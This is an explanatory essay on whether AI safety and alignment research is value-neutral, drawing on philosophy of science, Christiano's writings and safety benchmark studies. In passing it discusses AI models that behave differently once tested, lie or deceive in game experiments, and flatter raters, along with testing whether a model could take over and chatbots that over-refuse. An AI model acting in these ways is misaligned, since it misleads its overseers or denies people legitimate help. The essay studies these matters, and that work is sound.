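# Can technical AI safety and security work be value-neutral, or is it tied to ethics?

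## What it would mean for safety work to be value-neutral

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident, by misuse or by pursuing goals nobody intended. AI security, which overlaps with it, is work to protect AI systems from attackers and, in recent government usage, to protect the public from serious criminal or hostile uses of AI. Many people in both fields describe their work as technical and leave ethics to others. Critics answer that nobody can make a system safe without deciding what counts as harm, whom to protect and which errors are worse. Much of the dispute depends on what "value-neutral" means. The term roughly means "not dependent on any ethical or political judgement", but people use it for several different claims, which an example helps to distinguish.

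### A filter for a chatbot

Suppose a company wants to stop its public chatbot from helping people do dangerous things. It builds a safeguard filter, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that blocks any request or answer that scores as dangerous.

First, a team writes a specification that states precisely what the filter must block and what it must allow. It forbids instructions for making a nerve agent but allows an explanation of what nerve agents do to the body. The team also writes a threat model, which states what the company wants to protect, from whom, and what the attacker can do. The attacker might be a teenager who rewords a refused question or a trained chemist with a month to spare. Paid labellers then read thousands of conversations and mark each as dangerous or harmless according to the specification. Engineers train the classifier on those labels to score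 new text from 0 to 1, and they choose a threshold, say 0.8, above which the filter blocks the text. Finally, they test the filter on conversations they kept out of the training and report that it blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones.

The builders had to make ethical judgements, most obviously when they wrote the specification, but also when they set the threshold. Someone who asks for the lethal dose of a common painkiller may be a nurse or may be suicidal, and no quantity of chat logs settles whether the filter should let the request through. A lower threshold stops more poisoners but also blocks more nurses, and arithmetic alone doesn't determine where to set it. The training step is different. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores match the labels, and it would do this in the same way if the labels marked spam. An engineer who did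 only that part could truthfully say that the job involved no ethics, and a colleague could just as truthfully answer that the finished filter contains many ethical judgements.

### Alignment, technical and normative

The filter counts as safety work, and also as security work when the user is trying to build a weapon. It is less clearly alignment work, which concerns what an AI system is trying to do. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats alignment as a large part of AI safety, but not all of it. The filter sits between the chatbot and the user without changing the chatbot's own tendencies. Retraining the chatbot to decline dangerous requests by itself would be alignment in the ordinary sense.

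"Alignment" has two relevant meanings. Technical alignment is getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, whatever those goals are. Normative alignment is choosing the goals an AI system ought to have. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, calls this "ethical alignment" and takes it as obvious that research on it directly involves ethical values. Whether research on technical alignment does too is an open question.

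Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, describe a technical failure in which an agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners went round in circles, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, without ever finishing the race. We can call this a failure without an ethical theory, because the designers wanted the agent to finish. But technical success is little evidence that a system's behaviour is ethical. A designer's instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed or unethical, as Gabriel and Ghazavi point out, and a system that follows them faithfully will then do something bad.

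### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls the filter value-neutral could mean any of these:

- Neutral in purpose: no ethical or political aim explains why anyone does the work.
- Neutral in content: its findings presuppose no value judgement, so that people with opposed values could check them and agree.
- Neutral in use: the product serves any end equally well.
- Neutral in effects: nobody gains or loses by it relative to anyone else.

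Ward's *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* makes a similar division for the choices scientists face. Ethical and social values can justify a choice, motivate it, cause it, or be promoted or damaged by it. A choice can be value-laden in one of these ways but not another, so Ward thinks that many disagreements in the philosophy of science are only apparent.

The filter is plainly not neutral in purpose, because the company builds it to prevent harm or avoid lawsuits, not to find the truth. Ward calls the corresponding point about science "fairly trivial." Funders, for example, rightly spend more on human diseases than on koala diseases.

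The filter's purpose can depend on values without making its test results suspect. The engineers report that it stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. On a narrow reading, this means that the classifier agreed with the labellers that often. That claim is value-neutral, since a person who finds the specification absurdly prudish could rerun the test and get the same number. On a broader reading, the report is about danger itself, so it is only as sound as the labellers' idea of danger. Philosophers call this second kind of statement a mixed claim, an empirical claim in which a value judgement defines at least one term. The engineers' sentence allows both readings, and most people who hear it will take the broader one.

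The philosophy of science offers a definition of neutrality in use. In *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a 1999 book on whether science is value free, Lacey calls science neutral if, for any viable set of values, it offers accepted theories that people could apply to further those values significantly. Lacey distinguishes this from impartiality, which requires only that scientists accept a theory on the strength of the data and of cognitive standards. The code that trains the filter comes fairly close to neutrality in use, since with other labels it would produce a filter against spam or against criticism of the government. The trained filter is far from neutral in use because it is useful mainly to people who more or less share the specification.

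Neutrality in effects is the hardest of the four to claim for anything that many people use. Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude that no technology "of scale" leaves the balance of possible outcomes unchanged, because new technologies make some outcomes more likely, others less likely, and some impossible. The filter hinders the poisoner, but it also hinders a toxicology student whose honest question scores 0.83, and it spares the company some bad press. These effects would be the same whether the engineer who built the filter was determined to stop poisonings or had no opinion about poisons and just enjoyed working on classifiers.

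One of Ward's examples shows how a person's values can shape a choice that somebody else makes without considering them. Keira wants to save money, so she lists the ten cheapest dogs at the animal shelter and lets her son Randall pick one, and he picks the cutest. Her frugality shaped his choice, although he never thought about money. Ward finds the same pattern in research. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health, concerned that biomedical studies had long left out female organisms, encouraged researchers to collect and break down their data by sex. This guidance has since influenced many choices by scientists who may not know why it exists. The engineer who trains the filter is in Randall's position, because the labels reflect the judgements of whoever wrote the specification. An engineer can therefore truthfully say "I made no ethical judgement", but that doesn't show that the product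 is value-neutral.

### Two older debates

Philosophers argued over versions of these claims long before chatbots existed. One debate concerns the neutrality thesis, the claim that technologies carry no values and that only their uses are good or bad. Its stock example is the hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, notes that people often assert the thesis as obvious but seldom argue for it. The main exception is the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who defended it at length in 2014. Opponents cite counterexamples such as speed bumps and benches with spikes to keep homeless people off. Heyndels formulates the thesis strictly, as the claim that, necessarily, technological artefacts do not embody moral values. Because of the word "necessarily", one possible counterexample is enough to refute the thesis, but refuting it does not show that every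 technology embodies values. Someone who rejects it can still grant that hammers are neutral, and could grant the same for a method of training classifiers.

The other debate concerns the value-free ideal in science, the claim that non-epistemic values should play no part in judging whether a hypothesis is supported. Heather Douglas, the philosopher whose criticism of the ideal revived the subject, describes it as the view that judgements within science should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". The ideal is a claim about how scientists should reason, so examples of scientists who fall short do not refute it. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among specialists that the ideal is untenable, though defences of it keep appearing. Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, mention one by Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga.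 Menon and Stegenga concede that scientists may never remove non-epistemic values completely, but argue that they should still remove as much of their influence as they can. Some defenders worry about trust and want science to remain a source that people with very different values can rely on.

Both debates apply to the filter, because it is an artefact and its builders also make empirical claims about it.

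### Values outside and inside research

Epistemic values are qualities that indicate truth, such as accuracy and consistency. Non-epistemic values are ethical, political or social. The engineers' report has epistemic merit if the filter's error rates hold up on fresh conversations. Sparing a grieving person a cold refusal is a non-epistemic merit of the filter, and it is not evidence that the error rates are right. The distinction is not always clear, and Elliott and Richards describe two complaints about it. One is that scientists prize some features of a theory because they are convenient, not because they are signs of truth. The other is that even genuine epistemic values need weighing against each other, and ethical and social values may influence that weighing.

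The value-free ideal bars ethical and other non-epistemic values only from the internal part of research, where scientists evaluate evidence and accept or reject hypotheses. These values may still influence the choice of topic, the rules on how to treat human subjects and the use of the results. Elliott and Richards illustrate the difference with a nuclear power plant. Everyone agrees that whether society should accept the risk of a malfunction and build the plant is a question of values. Even estimating that risk, which looks like a factual matter, requires scientists to decide whether to count the safety records of all existing plants or only of similar ones, and some choices will tend to overestimate the danger and others to underestimate it. The main disagreement is over whether scientists may consider which mistake would do more damage when they make these choices, a problem that philosophers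 call inductive risk.

Decisions about the filter divide in the same way. Choosing to target weapons before gambling advice is an external decision, as is choosing to launch, and almost everyone accepts that values belong in both. The internal decisions come up when the engineers test whether the filter works. They have to decide which conversations to include, whether an answer with half the recipe counts as a failure, and how many trials are enough.

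The line between outside and inside is somewhat blurred. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, a study of machine learning for medical images, argue that values influence the choice of technique as well as the choice of problem. A researcher who cares about the environment may come to prefer fast models that need little memory, perhaps without noticing why. Similarly, a company might pick a small classifier because it is cheap to run on every message, and that classifier may miss things that a large one would catch. Cost has then affected how good the classifier is, but not yet the measurement of how good it is, and a defender of the value-free ideal only needs the measurement to be free of values.

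### The two positions

One view is that safety work is technical and the choices belong to others. Christiano (2022), in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, describes alignment as the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want. Solving it would let developers decide whether their systems produce sexual content or discuss politics, while customers choose among the systems and legislators set limits. As an alignment researcher, Christiano takes no side in those decisions, except to say that nobody should deploy a system that has a significant risk of killing everyone.

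On the other side, Dung holds that much of alignment research is "strongly value-laden", because its central claims contain judgements about which behaviour is desirable and because its mistakes can matter a great deal to the public. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on people's preferences as a stand-in. These critics think the work still contains value judgements that nobody has stated or defended.

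A defender of neutrality can propose that researchers state their findings conditionally, as in "if harm means X, then this method reduces it." Dung accepts that this policy, if it succeeds, would move the value judgements out of the research itself, but objects that alignment researchers do not consistently follow it.

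## Whether an alignment technique is a neutral tool

Technical alignment is most plausibly neutral in how it can be used, because its techniques are meant to work for whatever goals someone chooses. The best-known technique is training on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and engineers adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. The procedure contains no rule about honesty or politeness, so if the raters preferred rude answers, the same steps would produce a rude model.

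### Christiano's division of labour

Paul Christiano, who helped develop this kind of training, stated the claim most clearly in his 2022 post, where he leaves decisions about a system's behaviour to developers, customers and legislators. He thinks people of all opinions should welcome this, because otherwise accidents of training will determine how AI systems behave.

The argument relies on a definition of alignment based on a system's motives rather than its competence. Christiano explained in 2018 that an assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant was trying to do what the employer wants.

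But "what the designer wants" needs clarifying, and Christiano counted that as part of the alignment problem. Someone may want a cigarette and also want to quit smoking. A system that tries to do what this person wants must favour one desire or the other, or ask, and whoever designs the training influences which it does. So a value judgement can enter the technique itself, though a designer who notices it can state it and let the user change it.

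The definition also affects which problems people work on. Wei Dai, a participant in the 2018 discussion, objected that it excluded urgent problems from "alignment", such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by AI. Dai thought that calling these problems of competence suggested they mattered less. Christiano conceded that nobody should use a definition to set research priorities covertly, but still thought the problems were different enough to need separate names.

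### The exception for catastrophe

Christiano's one exception is a value commitment. He opposes deploying systems with a significant risk of killing everyone, which means he considers human extinction bad enough to override what a developer or customer wants. He puts the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%.

Calling a risk "significant" involves a further judgement. A commenter asked how Christiano would decide whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, posed such a risk. Christiano said he would test whether the model could take over if it tried, then look for reasons why its training might lead it to try. If both seemed plausible, the developers would have to explain why they were confident that it wouldn't. Tests can inform that decision, but placing the burden of proof on the developers depends on judging a mistaken launch to be worse than a mistaken delay.

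The exception does not weaken the argument much. It restricts what developers may deploy, but a method for making systems follow instructions works just as well for a developer who ignores the restriction. The exception is also compatible with Lacey's account of neutrality, which requires only that science be useful to any *viable* set of values, because a set of values indifferent to everybody's death is probably not viable.

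Christiano has a position on how people use AI, plans to campaign for it, and hopes to help states intervene if necessary. This undermines the picture of the alignment researcher as someone with no such position. He stays out of quarrels about chatbots' manners partly to keep them from weakening support for preventing catastrophe, so his neutrality is partly a strategy for promoting a value. Christiano says that some applications of alignment, such as stopping a system from doubling down on lies, should be extremely uncontroversial. That is probably right, but these applications still promote a value, even if nearly everyone shares it.

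### Who gains when AI systems obey

One commenter on the 2022 post set out the best case for a critic, without fully endorsing it. The critic would argue that customers can choose among AI systems only if there are enough of them, and economies of scale may leave a few large corporations building all the competitive ones. Alignment in Christiano's sense would then make the systems obey those corporations, or a government that controlled them. On some ethical views, such a concentration of power could be worse than extinction. The critic would ask why people don't work instead on AI that tries to satisfy the values of humanity as a whole.

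Christiano replied that the main danger of concentrated power has little to do with the number of AI developers. Getting things done has always required a lot of human labour. If AI takes over the work, the owners of capital may collect all the profit, and an oppressive state may need little human help to run. Christiano also doubted that any technique could let AI pursue humanity's overall values but not those of a smaller group. In Christiano's view, people who dislike what AI does for their political opponents should oppose AI development itself rather than hope that nobody can control AI.

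The doubt that a technique could work only for humanity as a whole amounts to a claim of neutrality in use, since a technique that works for everyone will also work for a faction. This worries the commenter, who nevertheless questioned whether it is always so. The values of a small group may not be well defined, because moral progress may require a large and diverse population whose members have roughly equal power. The commenter also suggested that AI companies could gain great cultural power without charging high prices, by giving all their systems the same ideology. Christiano thought this would be illegal if it served the companies' preferences and not their customers', or would at least make the companies a target for political opponents. He maintained that alignment is distinct from such applications "even if it facilitates them", which defends its neutrality in use but gives up the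 claim that its effects are neutral.

Two essays take this objection further. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* favors giving an AI system good values of its own over making it follow a particular person's intentions, but predicts that developers will find the latter easier and more tempting. It concludes that putting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) into existing power structures would be a huge risk even if technical alignment were solved. Those who want power most and fight for it most viciously tend to get it, and such an AI could keep a dictator in power indefinitely. *Alignment is not all you need*, from early 2025, argues that efficient markets would speed up the replacement of human workers and that power would accumulate with a few actors before governments could react. Even if the countries with the leading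 AI companies paid their own citizens a basic income, it would be hard to persuade the United States to share vast wealth with Russia and China.

Some people expect power to be spread more widely. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* predicts that consumer preferences and regulation will shape the values of AI systems much more than developers' own values will, because market forces already shape commercial systems this way. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* classes safety and alignment among the capabilities of AI systems, which customers will pay for because they need them more as they use AI for more important tasks. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) is more wary of these commercial incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic may be trying to build superintelligence, but they are also building products that must win and keep market share. An alignment technique developed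 under that pressure will tend to suit paying customers, who are a larger group than the developers but not all of humanity.

These are all forecasts, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what would happen without alignment. If unaligned AI would kill everyone, better alignment benefits everyone, including people who never give an AI system an order. If unaligned AI would merely be too unreliable to run a police state, most of the benefit goes to whoever commands the AI. Christiano's estimate of the risk is high enough to make the first possibility urgent, but low enough that the second remains quite possible.

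### Tools that transfer

Stephen Casper replied to Christiano in December 2022 in the post *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*. Existential safety is work to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. Casper called the post "a reply but not an objection" and agreed that inoffensive chatbots could damage alignment's reputation. But harms from self-driving cars, recommender systems and discriminatory software matter in themselves, and Casper argued that work on them would also help with larger dangers. Safe self-driving cars, for example, require ways to detect and handle unusual situations. Limiting discrimination by AI requires laws that define harm and give victims a remedy, and such laws could later slow the deployment of riskier systems. Casper also thought that people who work on catastrophic risk had turned natural allies into critics by dismissing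 their concerns.

Christiano agreed with most of this but clarified the purpose of his own research at the Alignment Research Center, which included methods for detecting when a model is working abnormally. He intended these methods for an AI system that knows it is being tested and behaves differently afterwards, or one that reports what a human would say even when it is false. Self-driving cars are unlikely to have either problem in a serious form. A reviewer who judged the research by its value to car makers would find many of its technical decisions strange, and trying to please that reviewer would push the research in the wrong direction. Christiano added that almost all of the work concerned very simple human preferences, with little need to infer subtle ones.

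Casper doubted that the tools were so specialised. Any misaligned model has a bug, in the sense that some inputs make it behave badly, and Casper struggled to think of a tool that would find only the insidious bugs. Another participant proposed a detector for untruthful answers, which would hardly help with a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian. Casper replied that the detector used a form of contrastive probing, which compares a model's internal activity on contrasting inputs, and that researchers could use a similar approach to look for other things.

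If Casper is right, techniques developed to prevent catastrophe are closer to neutral in use than Christiano's description suggests. Choosing which failures to study first still depends on values. Christiano is open about his choice and asks others to evaluate the work accordingly.

### Can an artefact have values?

Christiano's argument resembles Joseph Pitt's defence of the neutrality thesis in the 2014 paper "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Pitt holds that valuing something means endorsing a preferred state of affairs in a way that motivates action, which only people do. We can inspect every part of a bridge and find concrete and steel but no values. On his view, if a racist architect designs a bridge to keep Black people out of a neighbourhood, the values and decisions involved are the architect's, since the bridge makes no decisions.

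Boaz Miller replied in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) that technology has values in more than a figurative sense. He argued that artefacts are part of the normative order because of their material properties, and that because they last, their values continue to have consequences that their designers no longer control. A bench with spikes still keeps people from sleeping on it after the official who ordered it has retired or changed their mind. Pitt could call this a lasting effect of the official's values, so the disagreement is partly about whether a value must always be *somebody's* value.

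Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) reply to Pitt differently in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* They agree that nobody can see a value in a bridge, but point out that hardly anyone in the debate means the claim that designs carry values so literally. Saying that a design carries a value means that the design itself gives us good reason to expect the results of using it to accord with that value, and Pitt cannot refute that by inspecting a bridge's concrete.

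The most famous example is in Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads and parks in the twentieth century, built low bridges over the parkways on Long Island. According to Winner, the bridges kept out buses, and so kept the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on them away from the public beach. Bernward Joerges corrected the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). Regulations generally barred buses and other commercial vehicles from American parkways already, so Moses didn't need low bridges to keep them out, and there were other ways to reach the beach. Swoboda and Lauwaert answer that the bridges still work as a thought experiment. A thought experiment is enough to counter the strict neutrality thesis, but it is much weaker evidence that artefacts often carry values. Joerges's correction also gives Christiano some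 support. On Joerges's account, a regulation kept the buses out, and when a chatbot refuses to discuss an election, we can similarly blame the company's policy and not the training method.

Another of Winner's examples is a mechanical tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California. It was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600. Winner did not think anyone had planned this. Gabriel and Ghazavi mention a similar argument by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who suggests that AI favours centralised political authority because it needs large datasets and computing power. An alignment technique that needs thousands of paid raters could likewise favour large companies, whatever goals they train into their models.

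### A test for training on human feedback

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes proposed a more exact test in *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014). An artefact embodies a value if its designers intended it to promote that value and using it properly tends to do so. A sea dyke embodies safety because engineers build it to protect people from floods and it does protect them. A dyke built to protect people would fail the test if it made flooding worse, and so would a decorative wall that happened to stop a flood.

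The test gives different results for a trained chatbot and for the technique that trained it. Suppose a company tells its raters to prefer harmless answers, and the resulting chatbot does less harm as a result. The chatbot embodies the value of harmlessness, because the company designed it to be harmless and it does reduce harm. The technique doesn't embody that value, because the same procedure would produce a cruel chatbot if the raters preferred cruel answers. But the technique may embody the value of human control, since its designers meant it to give people control over AI systems and it does give control to whoever supplies the feedback. Christiano believes that control by people is better than control by accident. Whether the technique embodies a *moral* value depends on whether such control is good in itself or merely useful to whoever has it, including a despot.

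A commenter on Christiano's 2022 post asked OpenAI to tell users prominently that ChatGPT was aligned to raters the company had selected. Users who disliked its answers could then be angry with OpenAI rather than with the whole idea of steering a model. The request depends on the same distinction between the technique and the people who supply the feedback.

Critics of van de Poel, including Michael Klenk and Fabio Tollon, deny that designers must intend a value for their design to embody it. They think it is enough that the design makes certain results likely. This would make it harder for a technique to be neutral. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training on their feedback favours flattery, and these critics could fault the technique for that even though nobody intended it.

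### Agents that rank their options

Pitt holds that a bridge has no values because it makes no decisions. Swoboda and Lauwaert observe that this reasoning doesn't rule out values in AI agents, which choose among options in pursuit of a goal. Values serve to rank the options in a decision. An honest customer in a bookshop ranks returning an expensive book to the shelf above smuggling it out. Swoboda and Lauwaert say that an AI agent embodies honesty if a model of morality inside it produces the same ranking and the agent reliably acts on it. They don't claim that the agent is conscious or has beliefs and desires as a person does.

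Their evidence comes from an experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues (2023) with 134 text-based adventure games, in which players can lie, steal and kill to collect achievements. Pan and colleagues labelled the actions in the games under 13 headings, such as deception, killing and betrayal. One agent learned only to collect achievements. Another had an "artificial conscience", a language model that scored each action for immorality and made the agent less likely to choose actions with high scores. The agent with the conscience behaved better under ten headings and worse under three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. The researchers also compared versions of GPT-4. The version they told to be altruistic and to avoid lying, stealing and doing harm behaved better than the one without these instructions under every heading except deception, where it was marginally worse. A version that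 they also told not to care about achievements behaved best overall.

The results show that designers can make moral behaviour predictable to some degree. If the agents clearly embody values, the strict thesis is false. Pitt might still deny that ranking options is the same as endorsing one, and the same doubt arises in the simpler case of a thermostat.

Swoboda and Lauwaert's argument also contains a tension. They say that an automated teller machine, which reliably displays the correct balance, does not embody honesty because it contains no representation of moral concepts. Elsewhere they treat it as sufficient that we can reasonably predict that a system's output will accord with a moral value. The teller machine meets that standard for honesty.

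The techniques may not embody values even if the agents do. The conscience learned from examples that researchers had labelled according to people's ordinary moral intuitions. The same method would make an agent more likely to choose cruelty if the labels were reversed.

### Which values a technique can carry

Reversing the labels works because cruelty and kindness both fit on a scale from better to worse. Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that some values may be much harder to fit to a given technique, so engineers cannot finish the technique and leave others to add the values later. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. That suits ethical theories that tell us to produce as much good as possible, but it is less clear how to accommodate theories that hold some acts to be wrong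 whatever their consequences.

The artificial conscience illustrates the difficulty. Suppose an achievement is worth 10 points and the conscience subtracts 6 for a lie. The agent will lie, because it still gains 4 points. A penalty of 1,000 points would stop this lie but not one that gained 2,000, so the agent would still lie for a large enough gain. An infinite penalty would deter too much, because even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. An agent that maximises expected points would therefore avoid every action with any chance of turning out to be a lie, which might leave it with nothing it could do.

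Engineers can work around this. They can remove forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses, although they need a reliable way to recognise those actions. They can also state rules in words, as Pan and colleagues did when they told GPT-4 not to lie, but the results on lying were disappointing. Someone who shares Christiano's view could reasonably say that researchers should develop more techniques, so that people with different ethical views can each find one that suits them. Until those techniques exist, an engineer who chooses reinforcement learning because it trains well also makes some moral theories easier to build into the system than others.

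## Defining what counts as harm

Whatever technique engineers use to make a model less harmful, they need judgements about which answers are harmful and a way to measure whether the model then gives fewer of them. Both require turning "harmless" into a number, which takes a definition, a set of prompts, people or another model to judge the answers, and a rule for combining the judgements into a score.

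### How "harmless" becomes a number

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a much-cited paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful and harmless but chose not to define either word. They wanted to evaluate the training technique, so they mostly let crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) interpret the words "as they see fit".

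The researchers collected judgements about harm by asking workers to provoke the chatbot, for example by requesting help with a bank robbery or drawing it into toxic language. At each turn, a worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. As in other training on human feedback, the researchers used these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to score answers. To compare versions of the chatbot, they converted workers' preferences into Elo scores, which are best known for ranking chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means that people prefer the higher-scoring version about 64% of the time.

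The researchers made a choice at every step. They did not define harm, so the workers relied on their own ideas of it. The prompts came from people who were trying to cause trouble, so the scores are weaker evidence about harm in ordinary conversations. A worker might also have to rank quite different harms, such as an answer that insults an ethnic group and one that explains how to break into a car. Elo scores are only relative, so a version can score 100 points higher than its predecessor and still do a lot of harm.

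Harmlessness also competes with helpfulness, because a chatbot that refuses every request is harmless but useless. Preference models trained mainly on judgements of one quality did much worse than chance at predicting judgements of the other. Bai and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture of both and had to choose the proportions, though these mattered less for larger models.

Other researchers include a definition of harm in the question they ask. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models imitate human answers, includes one such question from the DICES dataset. For that dataset, 173 raters from the United States and India read 990 conversations with a chatbot and judged whether its last answer was unsafe for any reason. The question listed violence, unsafe advice, explicit material, bias and misinformation. Someone who considers a false claim an error rather than a danger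 would have left out misinformation. In one conversation, a user says that everything is fine, and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." A rater can't tell from the list whether that reply is considerate or manipulative.

The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on the prompts used to test it. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) argue that safety datasets contain too many clear-cut cases and too few on which people disagree. They took 5,692 existing prompts, had a language model write 11 versions of each, ranging from benign to plainly harmful, and selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range. A filter that does well on requests for bomb recipes may do badly on these prompts. Which set is the right test depends on whether the developer is more worried about terrorists or about offending customers.

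Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) still used human judgements of helpfulness, but for harmlessness it used the judgements of a model that followed a written list of principles. This moves the decision about what counts as harm from the raters to the people who write the list, and partly to the model that interprets it. Models interpret such instructions differently. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) had several models grade the same answers on six criteria. Their judgements were fairly close for violence, but for advice in regulated fields, Anthropic's Haiku stood out by marking most answers unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice. A laboratory that used Haiku as its judge would report a more dangerous chatbot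 than it would if one of the other models graded the same answers.

### What a pass rate hides

The last step is to combine the judgements into a score. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), examining which risks each covers, how it quantifies them and how well its measurements connect to harm in the world. Of these benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on pass rates, such as the share of harmful answers or of successful attacks. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of them justify the levels, by citing earlier research, industry standards or rules on acceptable use. The levels in the other 22 come from their creators' own judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated reason.

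A pass rate treats all failures as equally bad, which is itself a judgment about how bad each harm is. Fixing fifty failures in which a model tells a rude joke improves the score more than fixing one in which it gives a recipe for a nerve agent.

Yu and colleagues suggest one improvement, which is to multiply a model's failure rate for each kind of request by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, about 1 query in 2,000 concerned self-harm and about 1 in 17 concerned sexual content. The calculation is then:

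- Self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001, or one failure in about 90,000 queries.
- Sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009, or one failure in about 110 queries.

(The review prints a lower figure for sexual content, 0.0012, which doesn't follow from its formula.) On these numbers, failures involving sexual content are about 800 times as common. Few people would consider them 800 times as important, because one answer that helps a teenager attempt suicide could matter more than a great many explicit stories, and better data on frequency can't determine how much more.

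The reviewers accept this. They treat risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, and they call safety benchmarks normative, unlike tests of ability. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-2, but one could judge it less safe because it can help design weapons, which GPT-2 can't. They also found that 170 of the benchmarks test only for kinds of harm researchers already know about. The rest of the field's work is mostly on harms that somebody thought worth looking for but did not yet understand well, and almost none is on harms that nobody has foreseen.

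### Whose ratings

If a score depends on people's judgements, it matters how much they agree. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected ratings from 637 people, spread evenly across 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. The raters judged 1,000 prompts, each paired with an image a model had made from it. The researchers expected disagreement because they had favoured pairs that divided a smaller panel. Agreement among the raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

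Some of the disagreement followed group lines, but the differences were small, and their size depended on how the question was worded. When raters said how harmful they found an image themselves, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for people under 28 compared with those over 43. When the question was how harmful *other people* would find the image, the first two probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

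Small differences can still change a verdict. Many real evaluations average the ratings of three to five people, so the researchers simulated panels of five. Of the 450 pairs that concerned bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would probably pass. Raters trained in a written safety policy and two automatic classifiers also missed many of the bias cases that the larger pool found harmful. The researchers didn't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether the training or the backgrounds explained why those raters missed these cases.

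Two other studies suggest that demographic groups explain only a little of the disagreement. Li and colleagues had 100 Americans rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. More educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower scores, and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. But a language model's predictions of a person's ratings were typically off by about 20 points when it was given 100 of that person's own ratings, compared with 25 when it was given the averages for everyone. So individuals seem to differ in consistent ways that their age or income would not reveal.

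*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) reports that agreement between raters of AI harm scenarios averaged only 0.07, but it found no significant differences between demographic groups. A modest difference would be easy to miss in ratings this noisy, but the result is consistent with people disagreeing mostly as individuals.

The studies show that the score depends on whom the researchers ask. They don't prove that harm is a matter of taste, since some of the disagreement comes from raters who are tired or don't recognise a slur that others know well. A more representative pool doesn't fully solve the problem, because averaging lets a majority that sees nothing wrong with an image outvote the minority it insults. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that crowdsourcing, training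 on human feedback and written principles all fail where people reasonably disagree about morality. In their view, none of these methods gives enough reason to think that a controversial output is right, or enough political legitimacy to impose it.

### Dung's argument

In a manuscript marked as subject to change, Dung draws a conclusion about all empirical alignment research from how the field uses words like "harmless". Dung assumes that non-epistemic values influence many sciences, asks which sciences they influence most, and proposes two signs that a science is strongly value-laden.

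The results of technical AI safety research have direct and important consequences for society, and the risk of error is high, so researchers have reason to consider which errors would do more harm. Mixed claims, whose terms depend partly on value judgements, are also central to the research. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova developed this idea in a 2017 book on the science of well-being, where the judgement may be moral, political or prudential (about what is good for a person). For example, to support the claim "Long commutes reduce well-being", researchers need both data and a view about what makes a life go well. Values are therefore part of the finding itself, not only of the researchers' decisions about how to reach it.

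Dung thinks alignment research shows both signs. Companies consider alignment when deciding whether to release a system, and regulators may come to treat some systems more strictly because they are harder to align. Many people also believe the possible harms are enormous, from prejudice in chatbots to human extinction. Anthropic's researchers made a mixed claim when they reported that their alignment training made large models more capable. Accepting this as a finding about *alignment* means accepting that the training made the models more helpful and harmless.

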